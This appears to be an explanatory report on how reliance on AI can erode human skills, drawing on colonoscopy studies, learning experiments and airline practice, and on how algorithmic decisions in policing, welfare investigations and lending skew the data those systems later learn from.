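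### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate:

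adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer ÷ all colonoscopies

Patients of doctors with higher adenoma detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The rate counts patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, so a doctor who finds one adenoma in a patient and misses three others scores the same as one who finds all four.

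At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. As part of a randomised trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those done in the three months after, on days when it was off. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

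| | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma or cancer | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Across the 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centres. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. But doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, per colonoscopy (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the fall seems to have been mainly in less dangerous growths.

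The researchers suspect that doctors who had come to rely on the software were less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when such software was running.

There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused the whole fall. Days with AI were chosen at random, but the main comparison is between two periods, and other things changed between them. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. The study counted only diagnostic examinations, so the doctors' total workload may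 have risen by less than the number of colonoscopies did. Patients from the waiting lists may also have differed from earlier patients in ways the adjustment did not account for.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study had no data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects what they find. Chance may also have played a part. The centre with the highest rate before AI was introduced, 39.7%, had the largest fall, and an unusually good three months is often followed by a more ordinary period.

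The detection rate on AI days is also hard to explain. An earlier randomised trial found that this software raises detection by about a fifth, yet the centres found fewer adenomas with it than they had previously found without it. That difference could be due to chance. A busier schedule, different patients or a general loss of vigilance could also lower detection on both kinds of day, and these figures can't show which explanation is right.

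Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. This is more plausible than forgetting, and is close to what the researchers propose. A growth missed on a day without AI is just as harmful to the patient either way, but a bad habit needs a different remedy from lost knowledge.

### Contrary findings

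Sánchez searched for direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians and found only the Polish study, but two other colonoscopy studies are also relevant. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require laboratory tests.

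| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after using it than before. The AI therefore seems to have done no lasting damage to the doctors' skill, but they also seem to have learned little that lasted, perhaps because a box drawn around a polyp saves them from searching for it.

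Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp could plausibly have changed by anything from a 24% drop to a 12% rise. A modest loss is therefore possible, but one as large as in Poland looks unlikely. The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker because three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The less experienced doctors also had, on average, about 17 more months of experience by then, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

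Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. On this view, the effect is real but fades once the AI is gone. The third study does not fit this explanation well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Its doctors also worked both with and without AI, but their detection rate without it did not decline. Doctors who had found many adenomas before the AI arrived improved even in the rooms without it, while the others showed no clear change. The study had no group who never used AI, so it can't show how much the doctors would have improved without it.

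There is only weak evidence that experienced doctors lose the ability to find growths. The Polish study is better read as a warning that people used to having help may look less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues have since described their work as hypothesis-generating and want randomised trials in which doctors switch between periods with and without AI.

People may be more likely to lose a skill when they stop practicing it altogether. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The Polish doctors, by contrast, were still doing almost half of their colonoscopies unaided.

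### Experiments on learning and persistence

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned people to work with or without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants solved 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems and could get a correct answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up. The table gives results for the last three problems in each experiment.

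| Experiment | People recruited | Solved, AI group and control group | Skipped, AI group and control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 354 | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 667 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 201 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could meet that cutoff by copying answers. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI became available, and the researchers used that test to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

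How people used the AI seems to have made a large difference. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems on their own, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the control group. The few in the AI group who said they had not used the AI solved 89%. These groups had all done about equally well on the first test, but people in the AI group chose how to use it, so those who asked for hints may have been more interested in learning and might have done better anyway.

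Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons people gave up. After getting answers in seconds, they may have felt that ordinary effort took too long. They also had fewer chances to find out that they could solve hard problems by themselves. But the sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants got the same pay however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to struggle. Nobody retested them hours or days later. The experiments are good evidence of an immediate effect on effort, but much weaker evidence of what years of AI use would do to someone whose job depends on the skill.

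How easily people can access AI may also affect their skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They used the AI more when it was easier to access, and those who asked for its help did worse once it was gone.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial run by Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. In it, 52 mostly junior software engineers had to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half could also use an AI assistant. All the engineers then took a 14-question quiz without the assistant.

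Scientific American reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster on average. According to InfoQ (2026), engineers who asked the AI about concepts scored at least 65%, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Only about 26 people had the assistant, so the scores for each way of using it come from only a few engineers. The overall gap is more reliable, and the weakness in finding errors is worrying. DevClass (2026) quotes the researchers' concern that more capable AI becomes harder to supervise if people's own skills are weaker.

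### Which kind of help preserved learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment comparing two forms of AI help. It assigned students at random, which avoids the problem that keen learners may choose better ways to use AI. The experiment took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions based on teachers' guidance. These were designed to protect learning, chiefly by having it give hints instead of answers.

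| | Grades during practice, compared with no AI | Grades later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Most of the harm avoided |

Students with GPT Base used it as a "crutch" during practice and then did worse on their own than classmates who had never had it. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm. Students with the tutor got practice grades more than twice as high as those of students with only books, but they showed no comparable gain when they worked alone. A teacher who looked only at practice grades would have badly overestimated how much either AI group had learned.

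Across these experiments, people kept learning when the AI helped them find an answer and learned less when it gave them one. Only Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the form of help, so their result deserves the most weight. Even in their study, the better form of help mainly avoided harm. The ChatGPT-written mathematics help shows that larger gains are possible, but it was part of an exercise designed for teaching, and most people who use AI at work do so to get the work done.

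### How pilots keep their skills

Airlines have been dealing with this problem for decades. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), written by doctors and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, describes how airlines handle it and what medicine could copy. A senior pilot once called younger colleagues "children of the magenta line", after the line that shows the computer's route on cockpit displays. These pilots could follow the line but lacked the skill and confidence to fly without it.

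Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights when the workload is low or the weather is good. On a clear day with little traffic, for example, a pilot might disconnect the autopilot during the descent. These are good conditions for practice because small mistakes do little harm, the other pilot is watching, and the crew can switch the automation back on at any time. The instruments also show the pilot immediately if the aircraft is too low or too slow.

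Flying by hand exercises attention as well as coordination, because a pilot who controls the thrust has to keep checking the speed. In 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on automatic thrust to hold their speed as they approached San Francisco. They did not notice that they had set up the automation wrongly, and the aircraft slowed until it could no longer stay in the air. Crews can also stay involved while the autopilot is flying by regularly writing down their altitude, fuel and remaining time and comparing them with the flight plan.

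One of pilots' "golden rules" is to always understand what the automation is doing. If they don't, they reduce the level of automation step by step, or switch it off, until they understand the situation again. This rule works only if the crew can fly by hand.

Pilots practise emergencies in simulators because flying in good weather does not prepare them for an engine failure at night. Ong and colleagues say that the European Union requires 48 hours of this practice every three years.

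It is hard to say how much each of these habits contributes to safety, because airlines adopted them after accidents, alongside many other improvements. Ong and colleagues cite no trial that isolates the effect of manual flying. Studies of pilots also disagree about which skills fade. In the NASA-led simulator study, pilots' manual control held up well but their ability to track the aircraft's position did not. Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study linking heavy automation to weaker manual skills. Airlines would be wise to have pilots practise navigating and planning without automation, as well as manual control.

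### Countermeasures in other work

The obvious equivalent for doctors is to do some cases without AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter replying to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduling this "AI-off" practice. Ong and colleagues suggest a minimum amount for each clinician. The harm to patients could be small. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 2.9 percentage points, as the comparison of days with and without AI in Poland suggests, and doctors do a tenth of their colonoscopies without it, they will miss adenomas in about three more patients per 1,000.

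But the Polish study also gives a reason to doubt that AI-off days are enough. After the software was introduced, doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more than most hospitals would schedule as practice, and their detection rate in those procedures still fell. If the fall was a real loss of skill or care, regular unaided work did not prevent it.

Unaided practice may preserve skill better if doctors get feedback on it. Doctors who miss an adenoma usually never find out, whereas a pilot who descends too fast knows within seconds. A centre could run the software out of the doctor's sight during an unaided examination and then, before the patient leaves, show the doctor what it marked. The doctor would learn from each unaided case, and the patient would still benefit from the AI. This would take extra time, and nobody has yet shown that it preserves skill.

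Attempting every case before seeing advice works on the same principle and suits tasks such as reading scans, where a second look is quick. The evidence for it is indirect. The results from Bastani and colleagues suggest that people learn more when they have to do some of the thinking. The meal experiment showed that making people think first helps them resist wrong advice, but it did not test whether they could do the task better alone afterwards. The benefit would shrink if people began to make careless first attempts because they knew the AI would correct them.

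Simulators let people practise handling failures without harming anyone, and give immediate feedback. Eye surgeons already use them to rehearse a rare and serious complication, although Ong and colleagues say hospitals run these drills irregularly. They propose exercises in which the AI gives wrong advice or stops working, and unannounced breaks from AI to see whether staff can manage without it. Both would be good ways to find out which staff have come to depend on AI.

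Trainees need a different kind of protection because they don't yet have a skill to maintain. In *When Does AI Augment Work?*, Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) point out that the tasks easiest to give to AI are frequent, follow set procedures and are easy to check. Junior staff learn to judge harder cases by doing these tasks. An employer that automates them may save money now but find in ten years that nobody can review the AI's work. In the paper's example of a social survey, an AI may interview people and make a first pass through the answers, but researchers themselves design the survey and the system for classifying answers. This gives junior researchers practice in making judgments they will later have to check.

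Ong and colleagues suggest keeping AI from trainees until they are competent without it. This conflicts with the Norwegian trial, in which AI helped only the less experienced doctors. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving it to those doctors first. Both positions are reasonable, because early access is meant to help current patients and delayed access is meant to produce competent doctors for future ones. A hospital could achieve much of both aims by having trainees examine the patient first, then turn on the AI for a second look, with enough time set aside to discuss what they missed.

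None of these measures has strong evidence behind it yet. In a June 2026 article that Scientific American republished, Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, said, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now."

### Which skills can safely lapse

People have given up many skills to machines without much harm. Few adults do long division by hand, and satellite navigation has weakened people's ability to find their own way. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that what looks like deskilling may be "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to search every frame of a colonoscopy for polyps can concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They consider such a shift unsafe only if people lose the abilities they need when the AI is unavailable, working badly or misleading them.

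This is a sensible position, and it suggests that an organisation should preserve a skill if people need it to notice the AI's errors or to keep working when the AI fails.

| Skill | Needed to notice errors? | Needed if the AI or tool fails? | Can it lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long division | Rarely, since a rough estimate catches large errors | Rarely, since another calculator is easy to find | Yes, in adults |
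| Remembering a code library's exact commands | Rarely, since tests reveal most mistakes | No, since engineers can look them up | Yes |
| Finding faults in code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finding growths during a colonoscopy | Yes, since the software can miss them | Yes, unless the examination can wait | No |

By this test, the most worrying result from Anthropic's trial is the low score on finding errors. Engineers can look up a forgotten Trio command in a minute, but they can't check what an AI has written if they can't find its errors.

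A skill that fails both questions in the test may still be how people learn another skill that matters. Liu and colleagues point out that an adult can leave fractions to a calculator, but a child who never learns them will struggle with algebra. An organisation also doesn't need every employee to keep every skill. A benefits office could manage an outage with a few officers who can judge claims unaided, if the other claims can wait. It is harder to rely on a few people to notice errors, because errors can turn up in anyone's cases.

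People who keep a skill may still be unable to use it to check the AI. If an AI becomes so accurate that even a well-trained doctor can't spot its mistakes, the hospital will need other checks, such as comparing the AI's outputs with what later happens to patients. The hospital will still need the doctor's skill when the system goes down.

### Measuring augmentation over time

An organisation can't tell from people's AI-assisted work whether they are keeping a skill. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete with no enforced limits on AI. Two programmers can produce equally good work even if one uses AI to learn and the other uses it to avoid practising. Yao compared users' Codeforces records with entry to two major competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns were consistent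 with these competitions admitting people who used AI alongside practice and excluding those who used it instead of practice. The study did not assign anyone to either kind of use, so its evidence is only suggestive, but it shows the value of testing people without AI.

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, turn this into a measure of how fast unaided performance is changing:

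drift = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) ÷ time between the tests

If officers judge 85% of test claims correctly without AI in one year and 82% the next, their drift is −3 percentage points a year. Di Santi and Florida propose that organisations improve assisted results only in ways that keep drift at zero or above. They tested their measures in a computer simulation rather than a workplace, but the rule is simple enough to use. It should cover only the skills worth preserving, because otherwise organisations could not let any skill lapse. It is also too lenient for trainees, since a new officer whose score stays at 60% for two years would meet it without improving.

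Organisations that measure only the gap between people's performance with and without AI can be badly misled. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) gives an example in which people's score with AI falls from 90 to 85, while their score without it falls from 80 to 70. The apparent benefit of the AI rises from 10 points to 15, although people do worse both with and without it. The Polish centres may be a real case of this. The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas was 2.9 percentage points higher on days with AI than on days without it in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than before the software arrived. If the software did weaken the doctors' unaided work, a trial that compared only days with and without AI would have exaggerated its benefit.

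Wu and colleagues build the passage of time into their definition of augmentation. They set six conditions, three of which an organisation can check when it introduces a system and at regular reviews: 

- lasting value after counting the time people spend checking and repairing the AI's work;
- meaningful human control, including the ability to carry on when the system is down;
- clear responsibility for errors and recovery.

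The other three concern learning, career paths and a sense of purpose at work, and must be measured repeatedly over years. A system can meet the first three conditions at launch and later fail the second, with the same written procedures, because its reviewers have lost their skill or new reviewers never acquired it. This is a stricter standard than most employers use, and the white paper doesn't say how much decline would count as failure. But the paper is right to treat training and junior jobs as part of oversight, when many organisations would leave them to the personnel department.

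As Heydari points out, regular tests without AI show what people can do after using it, not what they could have done if they had never used it. A trainee may improve every year and still be well behind where ordinary practice would have taken them. To measure the difference, an employer could introduce the AI to half of its new teams a year later than the rest, and give everyone the same unaided test at the end of that year.

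## How a system's choices distort the data it learns from

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Police record more crime in the streets they patrol because officers there notice offences that would otherwise go unrecorded. Both are examples of selective observation, in which a decision determines which outcomes people see.

Selective observation becomes a feedback loop when an organisation retrains a model on the records its own decisions produced. In policing, the cycle has four steps:

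1. Prediction: the model estimates how much crime each area will have.
2. Action: commanders send more patrols to the areas with high estimates.
3. Record: officers log the crimes they find there, while similar crimes elsewhere go unseen.
4. Retraining: the model learns from the new records, in which the patrolled areas look worse than before.

The data can give a wrong overall picture even when every record is true. This can happen even if the crime rate stays the same, unlike in cases where a prediction changes the outcome, for example because patrols deter burglars.

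PredPol, the best-known product for predicting where crime will happen, used a formula from the study of earthquakes, in which each event makes others nearby more likely for a while:

predicted rate in an area = background rate + a boost from each past incident, which fades with time

The formula suits earthquakes better than crime. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), citing an article by Haskins, explains that seismographs are everywhere, so they pick up an earthquake wherever it happens. PredPol had only the incidents that police knew about, so it really predicted where police would record crime.

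### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced this cycle to a game with coloured balls, which let them prove where it leads. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to the crimes recorded in each area so far. Each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random. Red sends the officer to A, and black to B.
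2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds a crime, put the ball back with another of the same colour. If not, just put it back.

The share of red balls is both the model's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A tomorrow. An officer who spends the day in A learns nothing about B.

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate, so the right share is 50%. Ensign and colleagues show that the share of red balls instead settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting records:

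long-run share of red balls ~ Beta(red balls at the start, black balls at the start)

If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of red is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and a few chance finds in the first weeks largely decide the outcome. If it starts with 600 red and 400 black, the long-run share of red will almost certainly be between 55% and 65%. A longer history makes the result more predictable but not more accurate, so a police force that starts with skewed records will keep roughly the same skew however long it patrols.

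If the true rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get 52.4% of the patrols, but the urn model eventually sends every patrol there. The number of crimes found in an area depends on its crime rate multiplied by the number of visits, so B's slightly higher rate leads to more visits, which find more crimes and lead to still more visits.

In a simpler, hypothetical system, a police force starts with an even split of patrols between A and B, then divides each month's patrols according to the previous month's records alone. On average, the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by 10% a month.

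| Month | Share of patrols sent to B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 52.4% |
| 11 | 72.2% |
| 26 | 91.6% |
| 51 | 99.2% |

The force gets the right answer in month 2 because it patrolled both areas equally in month 1. It then treats the new records as if it had still been patrolling equally, and overshoots.

The urn changes much more slowly because it keeps every old record. Starting from 100 records in each area, it would typically need about 300,000 recorded crimes before it sent two-thirds of patrols to B. The proof shows the long-run result, but how soon a system approaches it depends on how quickly it discards old records. PredPol gave more weight to recent incidents, which helps a model keep up with real changes in crime but also speeds up the loop.

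### What residents' reports change

Police also learn about crime from residents who call them. These calls come from both areas every day, wherever the officer happens to be. Ensign and colleagues added them to the model by giving reported crimes a weight *wr* and discovered crimes a weight *wd*, which add up to 1. If *p* is the share of patrols sent to A, it settles where it equals A's share of the new records:

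p = A's records ÷ (A's records + B's records)

A's records = A's crime rate × (wr + wd × p)

B's records = B's crime rate × (wr + wd × (1 − p))

If the model uses only reports, *wd* is zero, *p* drops out of the right-hand side and patrols match the true crime rates. With any weight on discoveries, the area with more patrols still gets extra records because of those patrols. Adding reports therefore reduces the error but doesn't remove it. For the areas with rates of 10% and 11%, equal weights would send 53.6% of patrols to B, which is close to the correct 52.4%.

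Crimes reported by victims are a reliable guide to where crime happens only if residents report crime at the same rate everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only these reports. The simulation predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, whatever the true crime rate.

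### The Oakland simulations

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Some areas had 200 times more recorded drug arrests than others, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016). Lum and Isaac compared the algorithm's targets with estimates of drug use based on public health surveys.

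The American Mathematical Society reports that the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although their estimated rates of drug use were similar. This disparity came from the existing records, before any feedback. Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would lead to more arrests in the targeted places, and also found a feedback effect.

Ensign and colleagues applied their urn model to the same data, using the two districts with the most recorded incidents and a third chosen at random.

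| District | Past recorded incidents | Estimated drug incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest | 609 | 3.69 |
| Second busiest | 379 | 2.82 |
| Chosen at random | 7 | 2.36 |

The busiest district had 87 times as many records as the randomly chosen one, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. If patrols followed the estimated rates, the busiest district would get 56.7% of them when paired with the second busiest and 61.0% when paired with the randomly chosen district. When the urn was updated only with crimes that officers discovered, it eventually sent all patrols to the busiest district in both comparisons. The simulations covered 1,000 days, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day to imitate how PredPol gradually discounts older data.

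Applied to the two busiest districts, the formula shows how much residents' reports would help.

| Weight given to residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols sent to the busiest district |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 77.6% |
| 25% | 65.7% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 100% | 56.7% |

In the urn model, even a small weight on reports prevents the extreme result. But when Ensign and colleagues ran PredPol's algorithm, its estimates varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right rates. The algorithm seemed prone to runaway feedback even when many of the incidents came from reports.

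According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied to Lum and Isaac that it did not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a fair point about the product, and the loop should be weaker for a crime such as car theft, which police usually hear about from the victim. Other critics objected that PredPol learned from crime reports, not arrests. Lum answers in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were also a version of the police department's crime reports. Crime reports can still reflect where police patrol, because an official report can describe something an officer found on patrol. Both Oakland studies are simulations, so they show what the algorithm could do with such data, not what it did in a city that used it.

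### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues' correction adds one step to the urn model. After the officer finds a crime, the procedure draws a second ball and adds the new ball only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. The more often the officer visits an area, the larger the share of its records this step discards.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A and 100 go to B, with true crime rates of 10% and 11%.

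| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 90 | 11 |
| Share of records kept | 10% | 90% |
| Records kept | 9 | 9.9 |

In the raw records, A has about eight times as much crime as B. The records left after discarding are in the correct ratio of 10 to 11, but discarding wastes information. A force could instead keep all the records and divide each area's count by its share of patrols. This gives 100 for A (90 ÷ 0.9) and 110 for B (11 ÷ 0.1). Statisticians have long used this kind of weighting for surveys in which some people are more likely to be chosen than others. Reported crimes don't need this correction if patrols don't affect how many people report them.

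With the correction, the Oakland urn settled close to the true rates. PredPol's estimates remained noisy but varied around the right values. A police force could apply the correction without seeing inside the software, because it changes only the input data.

The correction assumes that officers find crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there is. If officers search twice as many people per patrol in A as in B, they will find more crime per visit there, and dividing by the number of visits will not remove the difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might then fail. Weighting also cannot make up for an area that nobody visits, because there are no records to weight.

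### What happened to PredPol

Around 38 cities were using PredPol in 2021, according to the EFF, a digital rights group. The company renamed itself Geolitica and planned to shut down at the end of 2023. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported that SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detection systems, had hired Geolitica's engineers.

Predictive policing continued after the product ended. SoundThinking (2025) says that the number of customers for ResourceRouter, its tool for directing patrols, more than doubled in 2024. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page covered a report by 404 Media that US Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial activity to suggest drivers for local police to stop. R Street Institute's July 2026 review, *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, calls the results of predictive policing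 mixed but describes its more transparent forms as promising as an extension of "hot spots" policing, in which analysts map recent crimes and send officers to the places with the most.

Going back to simple maps would not remove the feedback loop. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore with a PredPol-type model and two versions of hot spots mapping, and feedback affected all three. The PredPol-type model was on average the most accurate in seven of eight scenarios, and usually the fairest between Black and white neighbourhoods. But it amplified bias faster than mapping did, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some scenarios, patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac found in Oakland. The loop may therefore harm different people in different cities, so a city should test the system on its own records.

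### Welfare investigations

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Officials ranked everyone by risk score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year. The city retrained the model annually on data that included the results of these investigations, of random checks and of campaigns aimed at particular groups. The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and, because of a mistake by the city, its training data.

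About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, knowingly or not, compared with about 21% of people the city had picked at random. The data also included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set of that size would have had about 880. Yet age affected the score more than anything else, and younger people scored as riskier. The shortage of young people probably came from earlier choices about whom to investigate, because a model that scored young people as riskier would have brought more of them into the data.

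Rotterdam's records included investigations that found nothing, whereas the urn gains a ball only when the officer finds a crime. If the model flagged too many young people, those records could in principle correct it. But if it wrongly treated another group as low-risk, investigators would visit few of its members, and the next version's training data would contain little evidence of the mistake. Lighthouse Reports examined one year's model in detail, so its findings show that the data were skewed but don't measure how much each round of retraining added to the skew.

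Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems. Its model also learned from past investigations, and more than half of its training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although staff normally flagged only about 7% of people. In a test, the model wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with Western nationality. The city then reweighted the training cases by nationality and outcome, which removed most of the gap.

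But Lighthouse Reports found that in a live pilot in 2023, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and women than men. The city shelved it that November. Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The failure shows that a correction that works on old data may fail on new cases. It is not direct evidence against Ensign and colleagues' method, because their weights compensate for how often each area was checked, while Amsterdam's were designed to make errors more equal between groups.

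### Lending

Lenders rarely learn how the applicants they refused would have behaved. To find out, the online lender Monedo approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), by Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, some of whom had worked for Monedo, reports that 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind. The figure was 39% among the 39,579 applicants Monedo had accepted in the usual way.

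The gap partly shows that Monedo's selection worked, but it also shows that the lender's ordinary records contained little information about the people it turned away. If Monedo had relied on those records when deciding to approve more applicants, it would have expected far fewer defaults than it got.

Kozodoi and colleagues also simulated 500 rounds in which a lender scored applicants, accepted the safest, saw who repaid and retrained its model on everyone accepted so far. The default rate among borrowers the model chose appeared to be about 1.4% when it was tested on past accepted applicants, but was about 21% on a sample that represented all applicants. Training the model on the outcomes of refused applicants as well would have lowered its default rate by 6 percentage points on average.

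The lender's model improved from round to round as its data grew. Selective observation kept it worse than it could have been, but did not push it away from the right answer, as happened with the Oakland urn. The lender can correct the mistake of accepting people it should have refused, because it sees them default, but it never sees the repayments that people it wrongly refused would have made.

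### Why a human decision-maker does not break the loop

The urn model is the same whether a person or a computer decides where the officer goes. If a commander considers the forecast and agrees, the officer finds the same crimes and adds the same records. A benefits officer may investigate every claim on an AI's list and judge each one correctly, but will still not record the fraud in claims that were not on the list. The human authority and skill described in earlier sections can improve the verdict on each case without changing which cases people examine.

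People also have their own habits about where to look. The Markup (2021) reports that PredPol's founders ran a trial in Los Angeles and said arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. This supports the company's claim that its software was no worse than the analysts, but gives no reason to think analysts would break the loop. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial also did not cover how the distribution of police changed after long use.

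DUO, the Dutch student grants agency, already had a skewed way of selecting students before it began using an algorithm in 2012 to look for those who falsely claimed to live away from home. It was known in 2010 that staff mainly chose vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch, according to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that the algorithm drew on the "experience" of DUO's investigators. Officials visited almost 27,000 students between 2012 and 2023 and accused almost 10,000 of fraud. An investigator who reviewed the algorithm's suggestions would have been judging them by experience gained through the same kind of selection.

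Amnesty International describes a "discriminatory loop" in a Dutch system that checked childcare benefits and flagged non-Dutch nationals. Amnesty says the system adapted without meaningful human oversight. Oversight could have helped if someone had compared the people flagged with everyone who received the benefit. An official reviewing one file at a time would have had little chance of noticing the pattern.

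Overrides change the records only when they lead people to different cases, and even then they may not help. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated staff who used information the model lacked to replace some of its choices of borrower. Staff who choose borrowers still see only the outcomes of those they accept, and this selective observation did harm at every level of override. It raised the default rate by more than 5 percentage points both when staff overrode none of the model's choices and when they made every choice themselves.

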